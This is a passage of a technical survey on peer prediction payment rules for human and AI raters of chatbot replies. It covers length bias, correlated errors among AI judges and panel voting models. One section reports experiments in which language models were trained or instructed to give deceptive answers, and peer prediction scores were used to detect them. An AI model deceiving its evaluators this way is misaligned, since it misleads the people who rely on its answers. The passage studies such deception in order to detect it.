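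Coordinated misreporting can also look like an honest difference in how raters label. If ten raters agree to reverse all their labels, CAHU treats them as contrarians and pays them as much as if they were honest, but the organiser gets reversed labels. A few gold-labelled tasks will reveal the reversal if the questions have right answers. The organiser should also ask the raters how they understood the scale, since a misreading is more likely than a conspiracy and easier to correct.

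A group whose members all judge replies by length is more of a threat. As before, two of them earn 0.50 each and two careful raters earn 0.18 each, while a mixed pair earns nothing. Judging by length therefore pays better once more than about 26% of raters do it. Organisers who compared raters only within their own group, where scoring is easiest, would pay each member of the length group 0.50 however small the group was.

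### Alternatives to grouping

The determinant-based mechanism needs no score matrix and therefore no groups. But when there are five grades, extreme graders earn nothing under it, because they use only two of the grades, which makes the determinant zero.

To get around this, *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* proposes paying each rater for how much their report improves a prediction of the other's. The improvement is measured with the quadratic scoring rule, a standard formula for grading probability forecasts. A contrarian's label is as useful for predicting Bob's as an ordinary rater's label is, and an extreme grader's A is also informative. Any misreport that loses information about the peer's signal strictly lowers the expected payment.

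The number of shared tasks this takes isn't fixed in advance, but on average fewer than three are enough for a payment that is correct in expectation. The paper proves that when the number of tasks is fixed and there are two possible answers, no useful rule of this kind works with three or fewer tasks, and only the determinant-based payment works with four or five. A payment based on so few tasks is very noisy, so a rater needs to do many tasks before her pay reliably reflects her work.

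*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) instead uses a learning algorithm to construct the payments from reports. The method requires only stochastic relevance, meaning that any two different signals lead a rater to different expectations about her peer's signal. Contrarians satisfy this, but an accurate grader compared with an extreme one does not, because she expects the extreme grader to have seen an A whether she saw an A or a B. No payment based on that comparison can give her a reason to distinguish an A from a B, so the organiser should make sure some of her peers are accurate graders too.

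*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) considers organisers who know neither each rater's type nor how common the types are. It proposes two mechanisms, one that combines two existing mechanisms and one based on how informative raters' reports are about each other.

None of the rules based only on agreement can show whether the ordinary raters or the contrarians are right. Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, address this by giving gold-labelled tasks to only a few raters. The organiser estimates those raters' confusion matrices directly, then uses them to estimate the matrices of other raters who share tasks with them. Those raters then serve as the standard for still more, until every rater's matrix has been estimated. To set a rater's pay, the organiser adds up her chances of being right for each possible true answer, subtracts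 one, and pays her in proportion to the result.

An ordinary rater in the example would therefore score 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Carol would score −0.6 if she reported honestly and 0.6 if she reversed her labels. This scoring suits factual questions, where the organiser wants right answers, but not questions of taste.

Each link in the chain depends on conditional independence. In the earlier example of easy and hard replies, all raters are right 75% of the time and should score 0.5. The first rater, who is compared with gold labels, does score 0.5. The second is compared with the first and scores 0.82, because both struggle with the same replies, which makes the second appear to be right 91% of the time. The third scores 0.5 again, because her agreement with the second looks low for a rater who appears so accurate. The mechanism is supposed to treat raters fairly, but here their pay would depend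 on their position in the chain.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) offers a form of surrogate scoring for two-answer questions in which a rater may have as few as one or two tasks. The method assigns each task to three random raters and corrects a random peer's label for the crowd's overall error rates. Raters can differ in their error rates for the two answers.

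The organiser has to know which of the two answers is more common among the tasks. The organiser uses this to tell whether the crowd's labels are the right way round, so the method doesn't work if both answers are equally common. The method also requires independent errors. Liu and Chen write that their results extend to raters who are usually wrong, but their simplest rule for scoring labels would still pay Carol more for reversing hers. Asking for probabilities helps if Carol knows about her habit, because she can then see "good" and honestly report that the reply is probably bad.

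## Human annotation of AI outputs

People who label AI outputs usually choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, rate a single reply on a scale, or flag a reply as unsafe. Comparisons are the easiest to fit to the similar-task assumption, because the organiser can decide by coin toss which reply comes first.

### Shuffling the replies

Prompts differ in subject, language and difficulty, and one chatbot may usually be better at coding while another is better at recipes. If the two replies appear in random order, the first has a 50% chance of being the better one for every prompt. Raters who don't know which chatbot wrote which reply therefore can't use the subject to guess the answer.

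Shuffling the replies separately for each rater is better. The organiser then names the two replies in each pair X and Y by another coin toss, and converts every choice to those names before comparing raters. A rater who always clicks on the first reply picks X or Y at random, so she matches any peer half the time and earns nothing.

Separate shuffling also removes a joint shortcut from the easy-and-hard example, in which two raters could earn 0.3275 by marking every hard reply "good". When half the comparisons are easy and half are hard, two raters who pick the first reply in every hard comparison earn 0.2025. Honest work would earn them 0.205, so they still have almost no reason to read the hard comparisons.

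Organisers have to shuffle the order of the replies before raters see them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, and found that labels favoured reply B over reply A by 1.78 to 1. B may usually have been the better reply, or raters may have favoured its position. Suppose an organiser collected data with this imbalance, always showing B in the same place, and randomly swapped the names A and B afterwards. A rater who always clicked on B would match her peers on 64% of comparisons but on only 50% of the penalty comparisons, so she would earn 0.14 for no effort, compared with zero without the swap.

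Shuffling makes "first" and "second" equally common answers, but it gives less protection when raters can also report a tie, because some prompts produce more ties than others and raters may be able to predict which. An organiser who doesn't need ties should leave out that option.

### Cues that remain visible

Raters can still see which reply is longer when the replies have neutral names. Suppose the longer reply is better in 70% of comparisons, and honest raters are right 80% of the time whichever reply is better. Honest raters would then choose the longer reply 62% of the time. With neutral names, two honest raters each earn 0.18, while a rater who always picks the longer reply earns 0.12 against an honest peer. Two raters who both always pick the longer reply each earn 0.50.

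The organiser can prevent this by naming the replies "longer" and "shorter" instead of X and Y. Always picking the longer reply is then a constant answer, which earns nothing under CA. Honest raters still earn 0.151, because the penalty comparisons subtract only the agreement from their general preference for longer replies. Renaming the replies has the same effect as stratifying by the position of the longer reply, and works with separate shuffling.

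To handle several cues at once, the organiser can train a simple model to predict the winning output from length, formatting and other visible features. The organiser then labels the two outputs in each pair "favourite" and "underdog", and draws the penalty comparisons from pairs with similar predicted odds.

In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people favored longer responses most often in Hindi, at 85.6% of the time when they judged relevance. If individual raters chose the longer response that often, a rater who always chose it would earn 0.356 with neutral names. Two honest raters would earn more only if they agreed on over 85.6% of comparisons. The preference varied by language, so penalty comparisons should also be in the same language.

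Organisers can reduce some cues before the work begins. To compare answers about research papers, *RPC-Bench* (2026) took the three outputs closest in length for each question. It also hid the models' names and randomised the order and the left–right placement.

Difficulty is harder to control. Jha found that the majority label of expert raters differed from that of ordinary raters on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models and 51% of those between models far apart. These figures are rough because a tie-breaking rule settled many of the majorities, but they give no support for assuming that raters agree more when one model is much better, or for using the gap between models as a measure of difficulty.

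### Safety flags and rating scales

When raters flag replies as unsafe, there is no order to shuffle. Suppose half of the prompts are attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, and 40% of the replies to them are unsafe, compared with 2% for ordinary prompts. Also suppose that raters can see the prompt and are right 90% of the time.

If the organiser draws penalty tasks from all prompts, two honest raters earn 0.212 each. If both flag every reply to a suspicious prompt and nothing else, they earn 0.50. Stratifying by prompt reduces the 0.50 to zero, but honest raters then earn 0.307 on suspicious prompts and only 0.025 on ordinary ones. An organiser who wants raters to look for rare failures on ordinary prompts can't rely on rewards for agreement to motivate them, and should plant known unsafe replies or have experts check a sample.

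The organiser could instead ask which of two replies is more harmful, so that shuffling is possible again. This suits suspicious prompts, where the replies often differ. It doesn't help when both replies are harmless, and the comparison can't establish whether the less harmful reply is safe enough to publish.

Rating scales have a similar problem, because some prompts attract higher ratings than others. If each rater scores both replies, the organiser can subtract one score from the other and treat the result as a comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) did this with HelpSteer2, a set of rated replies, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. Subtracting the scores discards the overall level of the ratings and the differences between lenient and harsh raters.

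### Paying for comparisons that predict one another

*Carrot and Stick*, the mechanism by Chen and colleagues described earlier, replaces part of the similar-task assumption with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Comparisons no longer have to be independent of one another, but if a rater is more likely than not to prefer X to Y, and Y to Z, she must prefer X to Z with a higher probability than either.

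Alice compares X with Y, Bob compares Z with Y, and Carol compares Z with X. If Alice prefers X, she gains a point if Bob prefers Z and loses one if Carol prefers Z. If Alice prefers Y, she gains a point if Bob prefers Y and loses one if Carol prefers X.

Suppose all six quality orders are equally likely and raters identify the better of any two replies 80% of the time. When Alice prefers X to Y, other raters prefer Z to Y with probability 0.56 and Z to X with probability 0.44, so she earns the difference, 0.12, on average. CA would pay her 0.18, but it requires her to do at least two comparisons.

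The mechanism requires replies to have equal chances of winning in advance. It also requires raters to be alike and their choices to be independent given the state of the replies. That state can be something other than true quality. If all raters give long replies the same bonus, for example, the proof can use quality plus the bonus as the state, as long as raters don't use length to predict the winner in advance. If all raters choose the longer reply, each earns 0.33.

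Ordinary transitivity isn't enough to make honesty pay. In a counterexample from the paper, raters identify the better of two neighbours in the ranking 90% of the time, but the better of the top and bottom replies only 60% of the time. This could happen if neighbours differ in one obvious way and the top and bottom replies differ in many ways that are hard to weigh. When Alice prefers X to Y, Z beats Y only 44.7% of the time and beats X 55.3% of the time, so honesty costs her 0.107. (The paper misplaces a decimal point here, but its conclusion is right.) Honesty would pay again if raters told neighbours apart less than 70% of the time.

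Opposed tastes also cause losses. If 30% of raters prefer exactly the replies that the other 70% dislike, an honest member of the minority earns −0.048 in the 80% example instead of 0.12.

The paper tested the payments on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. With their real rankings, 78.5% of people received a positive average payment, compared with about half when their answers were random. About 77% of triples of sushi satisfied strong transitivity. This is encouraging for transitivity, but sushi has no obvious equivalent of "choose the longer reply", and the paper compared honest answers only with random ones.

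### Plain agreement on rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, without penalty tasks, for people who rank several replies. Alice gains a point for every pair of replies that she and a randomly chosen peer both ranked in the same order, and loses a point for every pair they ranked in different orders.

Neither answer is more common here, unlike in the toxicity example, because the replies are exchangeable in advance. If Alice thinks X is better than Y, her peer probably does too. The organiser shuffles the replies separately for each rater, so that raters can't all submit the same fixed ranking. The paper also suggests rephrasing the replies, but rephrasing could change the quality that raters are supposed to judge.

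The rule requires raters' impressions to be independent given the state of the replies. For each rater, impressions that put two replies in the right order must also be more likely than the same impressions with those two replies swapped. Some raters may be noisier than others. This ordering condition can fail if raters occasionally misjudge a reply very badly, even when strong transitivity holds.

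If the other raters are honest, honesty gives Alice the best chance of reaching any particular score. Honesty is therefore still her best strategy if the organiser pays a bonus to everyone above a cutoff, which CA doesn't guarantee. When raters rank different subsets, the organiser should score each rater against one random peer, because adding up scores from comparisons with several peers can break this guarantee.

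The guarantee held in simulations that met the assumptions. On the sushi rankings, real answers generally received higher payments than random ones, but not at every cutoff. The average payment fell as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking more.

The rule also works for a single pair. If a match earns half a point and a mismatch loses half a point, raters who are right 80% of the time average 0.18, the same as under CA, but with less noise. Alice needs about 27 comparisons before her expected average is two standard deviations above zero, compared with 58 under CA.

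According to the paper, the mechanism wouldn't work as well if raters could coordinate on information other than quality, such as the institutions of a paper's authors. The table compares the rules, assuming that length is unrelated to quality and that honest raters are right 80% of the time.

| Rule | Both honest | Both choose the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| CA, neutral names | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| CA, replies named "longer" and "shorter" | 0.18 | 0 |
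| *Carrot and Stick* | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Plain agreement on one pair | 0.18 | 0.50 |

An organiser who is worried about length should therefore choose CA with length-based names over either of the mechanisms designed for comparisons.

### Biases that raters share

A preference for longer replies doesn't necessarily reflect bias, because longer replies may be better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters chose the output designed to be of higher quality in 66.9% of comparisons. The researchers estimate that about 11 of the 17 percentage points above chance are associated with length. They warn that quality and length were strongly correlated, so the estimate can't separate a bias towards long outputs from a correct preference for better ones.

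Evidence on formatting is weaker. In a test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text). They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, which could easily be chance with only 60 choices.

To separate bias from quality, the organiser needs comparisons with known answers, including some in which the shorter reply is better. Suppose each reply is equally likely to be better, and raters are right 90% of the time when the longer one is better and 70% when the shorter one is, with errors that are otherwise independent. The correlation between two raters' errors is then about 0.06, and detecting it would take well over 300 comparisons with known answers and four raters each. Detecting the difference between 90% and 70% takes about 30 comparisons, half of them with the shorter reply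 better. Testing a suspected cause directly therefore takes far fewer comparisons than looking for correlated errors.

Naming the replies by length also makes the raters' errors independent given the truth in this example. With neutral names, length is a hidden reason for two raters to make the same mistake, and it raises their pay from 0.18 to 0.20. With length-based names, each rater has one error rate when the longer reply is better and another when the shorter reply is better. The Dawid-Skene model allows this difference, and the raters no longer earn the extra 0.02.

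The final labels are still biased toward longer replies, though. The majority vote of three raters is wrong on 3% of comparisons where the longer reply is better and on 22% of those where the shorter reply is better. A chatbot trained on these labels could learn to write unnecessarily long replies.

To test whether a confident tone influences raters, the organiser can prepare a cautious and a confident version of the same answer and show raters one or the other at random, always alongside the same competing answer. If the confident version wins more often, tone has influenced the raters. Whether this is an error depends on whether the confidence was justified.

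Common guidelines can have the same effect as a shared bias. If raters follow a guideline to prefer replies with sources, they will agree more often even when the sources are useless. To measure this effect, the organiser can write two reasonable versions of the guidelines and assign raters to them at random. If raters match on 74% of comparisons within a version and 66% across versions, eight percentage points of agreement come from sharing the same wording. The organiser can then use gold-labelled comparisons to find out which version produces more accurate labels.

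### Raters who use AI models

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. This estimate is a poor guide to current preference labelling because models have changed a great deal since then, and the temptation to paste two replies into a model to save one click differs from the temptation to have it write a summary.

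An organiser can estimate how many of their own project's labels are copied from AI by using comparisons that a popular model is known to get wrong. Some raters do these comparisons under supervision, without access to the model, and the rest work as usual. Suppose supervised raters choose the wrong reply 25% of the time, and a person who copied the model would choose it 95% of the time. If the unsupervised raters choose it 39% of the time, about 20% of their labels are copies, because (39 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.2. The estimate assumes that the two groups are otherwise equally accurate, so the organiser should assign raters to them at random. It also misses people who copy a model that makes different mistakes.

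If copying is common, the organiser can use conditioned CA. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it was better than CA at identifying simulated annotators who copied GPT-4's preference labels.

### How much raters differ

MultiPref is useful for studying differences between raters because two ordinary crowd workers and two experts labelled every comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 227 people took part, and experts were those with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* found that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

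Jha found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of MultiPref's comparisons. Jha then compared experts with crowd workers on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, a second dataset, the benchmark's builders and the recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

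The reversals could come from ordinary mistakes, so these figures don't show that expertise changes people's preferences. If all four raters were right 80% of the time, with independent errors and no ties, the two pairs would choose opposite winners on 11% of the comparisons where the raters within each pair agreed.

A better test uses every comparison on which the four raters, two experts and two crowd workers, split two against two. There are three ways to divide four people into pairs, so if being an expert makes no difference, a third of these splits should put the experts on one side and the crowd workers on the other. A larger share means that the groups differ in accuracy or taste, and gold-labelled comparisons can help show which. The test doesn't require independent errors, and it works equally well for groups from different countries or with different values.

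How much such differences matter depends on how the organiser uses the labels. Both groups ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, even though they often disagreed about individual comparisons. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching groups would change the order with probability 0.86. Peer prediction pays for individual labels, so disagreements about them can matter even when the ranking of models is stable.

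As with lenient and harsh raters, a group that is simply stricter about safety doesn't need its own score matrix. Suppose instead that one group flags only mockery of religion, the other flags only mockery of the government, and each kind of mockery makes up 10% of replies. Honest raters from different groups then earn an average of −0.02 when paired. If both groups also flag dangerous replies, which make up another 10%, the average rises to 0.12, but honest flags on the disputed topics still lose money.

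There is seldom enough data to fit a matrix to each pair of raters. MultiPref has 41,844 labels, or 184 per rater on average, but two raters would share only about 2.4 comparisons if the work were spread evenly. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) required at least 50 labels per rater for development and 10 for evaluation. After the researchers separated the two sets by date and prompt, only 80 raters had enough labels.

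Some projects can't be audited. Jha could not use the PRISM dataset, because only one person rated each conversation, or HelpSteer2, because its release combined the raters' scores. Organisers should have several people label the same items and keep each person's labels.

### Independence when there is no right answer

If people reasonably prefer different replies, conditional independence needs another definition. One option is to condition on the share of a population that would prefer a given reply, instead of on the true answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of raters who prefer a reply as a "soft label", which a reward model can learn to reproduce.

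Suppose 70% of a population prefers X, and the organiser picks two people at random who don't influence each other. Both prefer X with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so their choices are independent given the share. Whether their choices count as independent depends on who counts as the population. If half the people are in a group where 90% prefer X and half are in one where 10% do, two people chosen at random from everyone agree 50% of the time, but two from the same group agree 82% of the time.

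With separately shuffled replies, the payment for honesty is:

payment = 2 × variance, across comparisons, of the share who prefer X

In the usual example, the share is 80% or 20%, so the variance is 0.09 and the payment is 0.18. When a population is evenly divided on every comparison, honest raters earn nothing. Paying for agreement therefore gives raters the least reason to think carefully about the most controversial comparisons. If the organiser wants to learn about those comparisons, a flat rate is better.

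This kind of independence is easier to satisfy, but it can hold even when annotators share a tendency. If they all lean towards long replies, the share who prefer the long reply rises, and individual choices remain independent given that share. The organiser has to decide whether a preference for length is a mistake or a taste that the chatbot should satisfy.

Soft labels also need more raters than most projects have. If a population is evenly divided between two labels, four raters will all agree one time in eight, so a unanimous label doesn't prove that the population agrees.

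### A worked audit

Suppose a company wants 5,000 comparisons of replies from two versions of its chatbot, half in English and half in Hindi. It has 60 bilingual raters, half of them specialists, and wants two specialists and two non-specialists on each comparison. The pilot results below are invented for illustration.

The company starts with a pilot of 400 comparisons, 200 in each language, paid at a flat rate. It hides the version names, shuffles the replies separately for each rater and doesn't allow ties. It stores each rater's choice along with the position, length and formatting of both replies, the topic and the time taken.

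Experts verify which reply is right for 100 comparisons in each language. The company picks these at random from all comparisons with a checkable answer, so that they aren't all easy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers chose their four test questions for crowd workers from examples with very high agreement. Such questions show only whether raters understood the task.

The company first checks positions. Raters choose the first reply 51% of the time, so there is no sign of widespread clicking without reading. It then looks for visible cues, and only length predicts the choices:

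| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the longer reply | 62% | 80% |
| Two raters match | 68% | 72% |
| Honest work earns, with neutral names | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Always choosing the longer reply earns, with an honest peer | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Honest work earns, with length-based names | 0.151 | 0.04 |

In Hindi, raters could earn more by ignoring the content. Length-based names would stop that, but would leave very little reward for honest work. The median comparison in *JudgmentBench* took 1.92 minutes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* paid $12 an hour, and at that rate the comparison costs about 38 cents. A point would then have to be worth more than $2.54 in English and $9.60 in Hindi to make reading worthwhile.

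The verified comparisons show why raters prefer longer replies. In English, raters choose correctly about 80% of the time whether the longer or the shorter reply is better, so they prefer longer replies because those are better more often. In Hindi, raters choose correctly 92% of the time when the longer reply is better, but 37% of the time when the shorter one is. Adding more raters would make the Hindi labels worse when the shorter reply is better, because the majority usually chooses the longer one.

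The company next checks the English raters' errors for other shared causes and finds no significant correlation. With four raters on each of 100 verified comparisons, it would probably have detected a correlation of 0.12 or more. A test with planted AI mistakes suggests that few raters copy a model.

Finally, it counts the comparisons on which the raters split two against two. There are 61, and in 22 of them the two specialists agreed with each other and disagreed with the other two raters. About 20 would be expected if the groups didn't differ, and more than 28 would have been a warning that they did.

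Other results would have called for other rules:

| Outcome of the pilot | Scoring rule |
|---|---|
| No visible cue predicts choices | Plain agreement, with separate shuffling |
| A cue predicts choices, but honest work still pays enough after renaming | CA with replies named by the cue |
| Honest work pays almost nothing after renaming | A flat rate with random expert checks |
| No cue, strong transitivity holds, and each rater does only one comparison | *Carrot and Stick* |
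| Many raters copy an AI model | A flat rate with expert checks, or conditioned CA if there is no expert |
| Groups of raters prefer opposite replies | A score matrix for each pair of groups |
| Most comparisons divide people evenly | A flat rate, with the share on each side as the label |

The company should use CA with length-based names for the English comparisons, and draw the penalty comparisons from English only. For Hindi, it should generate new pairs of similar length and repeat the pilot. If it has to use the existing Hindi replies, it should pay a flat rate, have experts check a random sample, and warn raters that the shorter reply is often the right one.

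## AI models as raters

AI models now judge much of what other AI models write, for example by flagging unsafe replies or choosing the better of two answers. In some ways these judges fit the theory better than people do, because an organiser can send each reply in a separate call, so a judge's report can't depend on other tasks, and the judges can't talk to one another. But a judge trained to earn a high score can learn to exploit visible task types, as a person would. Conditional independence is also doubtful, because many models learned from the same text.

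### Independent given the prompt, but not given the truth

An AI model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Separate calls use fresh randomness, so their answers are independent once the prompt is fixed. This differs from conditional independence, which requires the answers to be independent when only the true answer is fixed and the prompt can vary.

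The AI model from the copying example shows the difference. It leans towards the right answer on 70% of replies but doesn't always give the answer it leans towards. Suppose an organiser calls it three times per reply and treats the calls as three raters. For any given reply, the calls are independent. Any two of them match on 82% of replies, which under the Dawid-Skene model would mean that each is right 90% of the time, but each is actually right 66% of the time. The organiser would expect the majority of the three calls to be right 97% of the time, but it is right only 69% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model fits the labels perfectly, but with the answer the AI model leans towards in place of the true answer.

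In October 2026, Khalaf and colleagues reported a test of both kinds of dependence. They ran eight AI judges 100 times each on 20 prompts from BeaverTails, a set of requests and replies labelled for safety. For each prompt, they measured how far the eight judges' answers depended on one another, then shuffled each judge's answers to see how much dependence chance would produce. One of the 20 prompts failed the test at the 5% level, as expected by chance. The average correlation between two judges' answers within a prompt was between −0.10 and 0.15. Across prompts, the correlations reached 0.69.

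The first result is unsurprising, since nothing connects one call with another. It supports Khalaf and colleagues' method for deciding which model to call next on a given prompt. It is not evidence for or against the Dawid-Skene model, which fails if judges tend to be wrong on the same prompts, even if their answers are independent within each prompt.

The correlation of 0.69 measures agreement between the judges' answers, not their errors. Two judges who both recognise unsafe replies will agree for that reason alone. If safe and unsafe replies are equally common, two judges with 80% accuracy and independent errors would have a correlation of 0.36, and they would need about 92% accuracy to reach 0.69. In an example from the same dataset, the judges the method called were right about 75–80% of the time. Shared errors therefore probably explain part of the 0.69 correlation, though 20 prompts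 are too few to say how much.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Comparing judges' errors on tasks with known answers gives a clearer measure. As mentioned earlier, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. For equally accurate judges, a standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

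Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, in the sense that the average error of either group would vary equally from task to task. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 2.6.

Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and the chance of an error varies from reply to reply according to a beta distribution, a common choice for such calculations. If the judges' errors were independent, the majority of nine would be right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the majority would be right 84% of the time, which is worse than three independent judges would do. A unanimous vote of the nine would be wrong about 4% of the time, compared with about four times in a million if their errors were independent.

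Using models from several developers helps to the extent that their errors are less correlated than those of models from one developer. As an invented example, suppose the correlation is 0.6 between models from the same developer and 0.3 between models from different developers.

| Panel | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|
| Nine models from one developer | 1.6 |
| One model from each of three developers | 1.9 |
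| Three models from each of three developers | 2.3 |

Three AI judges from different developers provide more independent information here than nine from the same developer. Expanding the mixed panel from three judges to nine adds the equivalent of less than half an independent judge.

Shared errors also raise CA scores. With 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.39, two judges would each score 0.305, compared with 0.18 if their errors were independent. An organiser who keeps the highest scorers could therefore end up with the largest family of similar models. With the correlations in the table, a judge compared with three models from its own developer and three from others would average 0.324, while an equally accurate judge compared only with other developers' models would average 0.276. Comparing each judge only with other developers' models removes this advantage.

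### A voting rule that allows for dependence

Balasubramanian and colleagues replace the independence assumption with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence one another. Here it describes how judges' votes go together. If a vote is 1 or 0, the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to:

exp(Σ h(j) × vote(j) + Σ W(j, k) × vote(j) × vote(k))

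The first sum is over the judges and the second is over all pairs of judges. h(j) describes judge j's tendency to vote 1 and may depend on the true answer. W(j, k) is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together, and negative if they tend not to.

If the W values are the same for both true answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold that allow for the dependence. If they differ, the best rule also takes into account which judges voted together, because the pattern of agreement is evidence about the true answer. For instance, judges might all react alike to unsafe replies but divide unpredictably on safe ones.

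In one example with three judges, the first and third share training data and prompts, and they vote alike about 93% of the time, whichever answer is right. On one item, the first judge votes 0 and the other two vote 1. A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence gives a 96.8% chance that the right answer is 1, while the correct probability is 3.8%.

The example proves that knowing every judge's accuracy isn't enough, but it is an extreme case. The two similar judges are both worse than chance, and this combination of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. The probabilities given for all eight combinations imply that assuming independence lowers overall accuracy from 86.2% to 83.8%.

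The same mistake can happen with competent judges. Suppose two models from one developer are each right 80% of the time and always agree, while a third judge is right 85% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. If the pair says "good" and the third says "bad", assuming independence gives a 74% chance that the reply is good, but the correct figure is 41%. Even if the pair sometimes disagrees, the third judge's label is the better guess when both models contradict it, provided the correlation between the pair's errors is above about 0.55.

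Balasubramanian and colleagues also tried the method with six judges on three datasets. The judges were two Claude models, two Llama 4 models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They had to decide whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. The method learned from unlabelled votes, and the researchers used the known answers to measure its accuracy:

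| Task | Ising, W depends on the answer | Ising, same W for both answers | Weighted vote assuming independence | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Toxicity | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Summaries | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

A gain of seven or eight points over the weighted vote is large for a method that needs no extra labels. The result for summaries is less certain, because each of the 20 trials used 1,000 of the 1,100 items for training and only about 100 for testing. The table compares only ways of combining votes, so it doesn't show whether the panel did better than its best member.

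The method needs a fairly large panel. With six judges, the fuller model has 43 unknowns and the votes provide 63 free frequencies. With five judges, both numbers are 31, so no frequencies are left over to test the model. The simpler model has spare frequencies with five or more judges. Like the earlier tests without gold labels, neither model can detect a mistake that every judge makes. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the fitted model on a small labelled set and checking whether different random starting points give similar results.

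### Peer prediction for written answers

The methods so far combine or score short labels. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to whole written answers, both to evaluate language models and to train them. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, compares their answers. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores:

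1. Choose one model as the source, whose answer is to be scored, and another as the target.
2. Ask the expert how probable the target's exact answer is, without showing it the source's answer.
3. Show it the source's answer and ask again.
4. Add the logarithm of the second probability to the source's score and subtract the logarithm of the first.
5. Repeat for every target and every expert.

An answer therefore earns points if it makes the other models' answers easier to predict. In the original worked example, if Alice says "good", the probability that Bob does too rises from 0.50 to 0.68. She scores log(0.68/0.50), or about 0.31, if he agrees, and loses about 0.45 if he doesn't. Her average score is 0.066.

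The scoring rule itself needs no penalty tasks, because the expert's first prediction takes their place. The questions also don't have to look alike in advance. In the wine example, an expert who knows how common wine is in restaurants already expects "yes", so a source who guesses "yes" just because the place is a restaurant adds no information and earns zero. But if the expert doesn't know the base rates, the guess would still earn a reward.

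Qiu and colleagues replace the similar-task assumption with the assumption that all the models, including the experts, start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score. The proof does not use conditional independence. As under CA, distorting an answer loses information about the peers' answers, whatever the reason the answers are related.

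A second theorem allows the models to have different beliefs, provided that these are independent draws from one population and that there are enough answering models and experts. For example, if there are four possible answers and both of the theorem's limits on the beliefs equal 1, it takes about 1,500 answering models and as many experts to guarantee with 95% confidence that no model can gain more than 0.1 by departing from honesty. The main experiments used only a handful of models, often with a single expert, so the theorem can't be used to support their results.

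### Results with weak experts

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. For the training experiment, they made Llama 3.1 8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score, which they computed using an expert model with 135 million parameters. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

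Another experiment tested whether peer prediction scores could distinguish an honest model from a copy of it instructed to deceive. Across 36 combinations of expert and answering model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, with only one combination below half. Direct ratings by an AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size.

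Qiu and colleagues explain that a weaker expert does better because it relies on the source's answer, whereas an expert that can answer the question alone has little need for it. A misleading answer therefore harms the weaker expert's predictions more and earns a lower score.

However, detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes. On individual questions, the correlation between the score and whether the answer was correct was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Direct ratings by a 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. These correlations look low partly because an answer is either right or wrong, while the score varies continuously. Averaging scores and accuracy over whole fields gave a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

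The organiser therefore needs to test the expert before using it. Qiu and colleagues advise trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the one whose scores best match correctness. The test questions should be the kind the organiser cares about, because an expert that works for mathematics may fail for general knowledge.

### Models that learned the same mistake

Under the first theorem, honesty is still an equilibrium when models share training data. If several models learned the same false claim from the same web pages, each predicts that the others will repeat it, and so does an expert trained on those pages. But an honest model reports what it learned, so it will repeat the false claim and may earn a high score for it.

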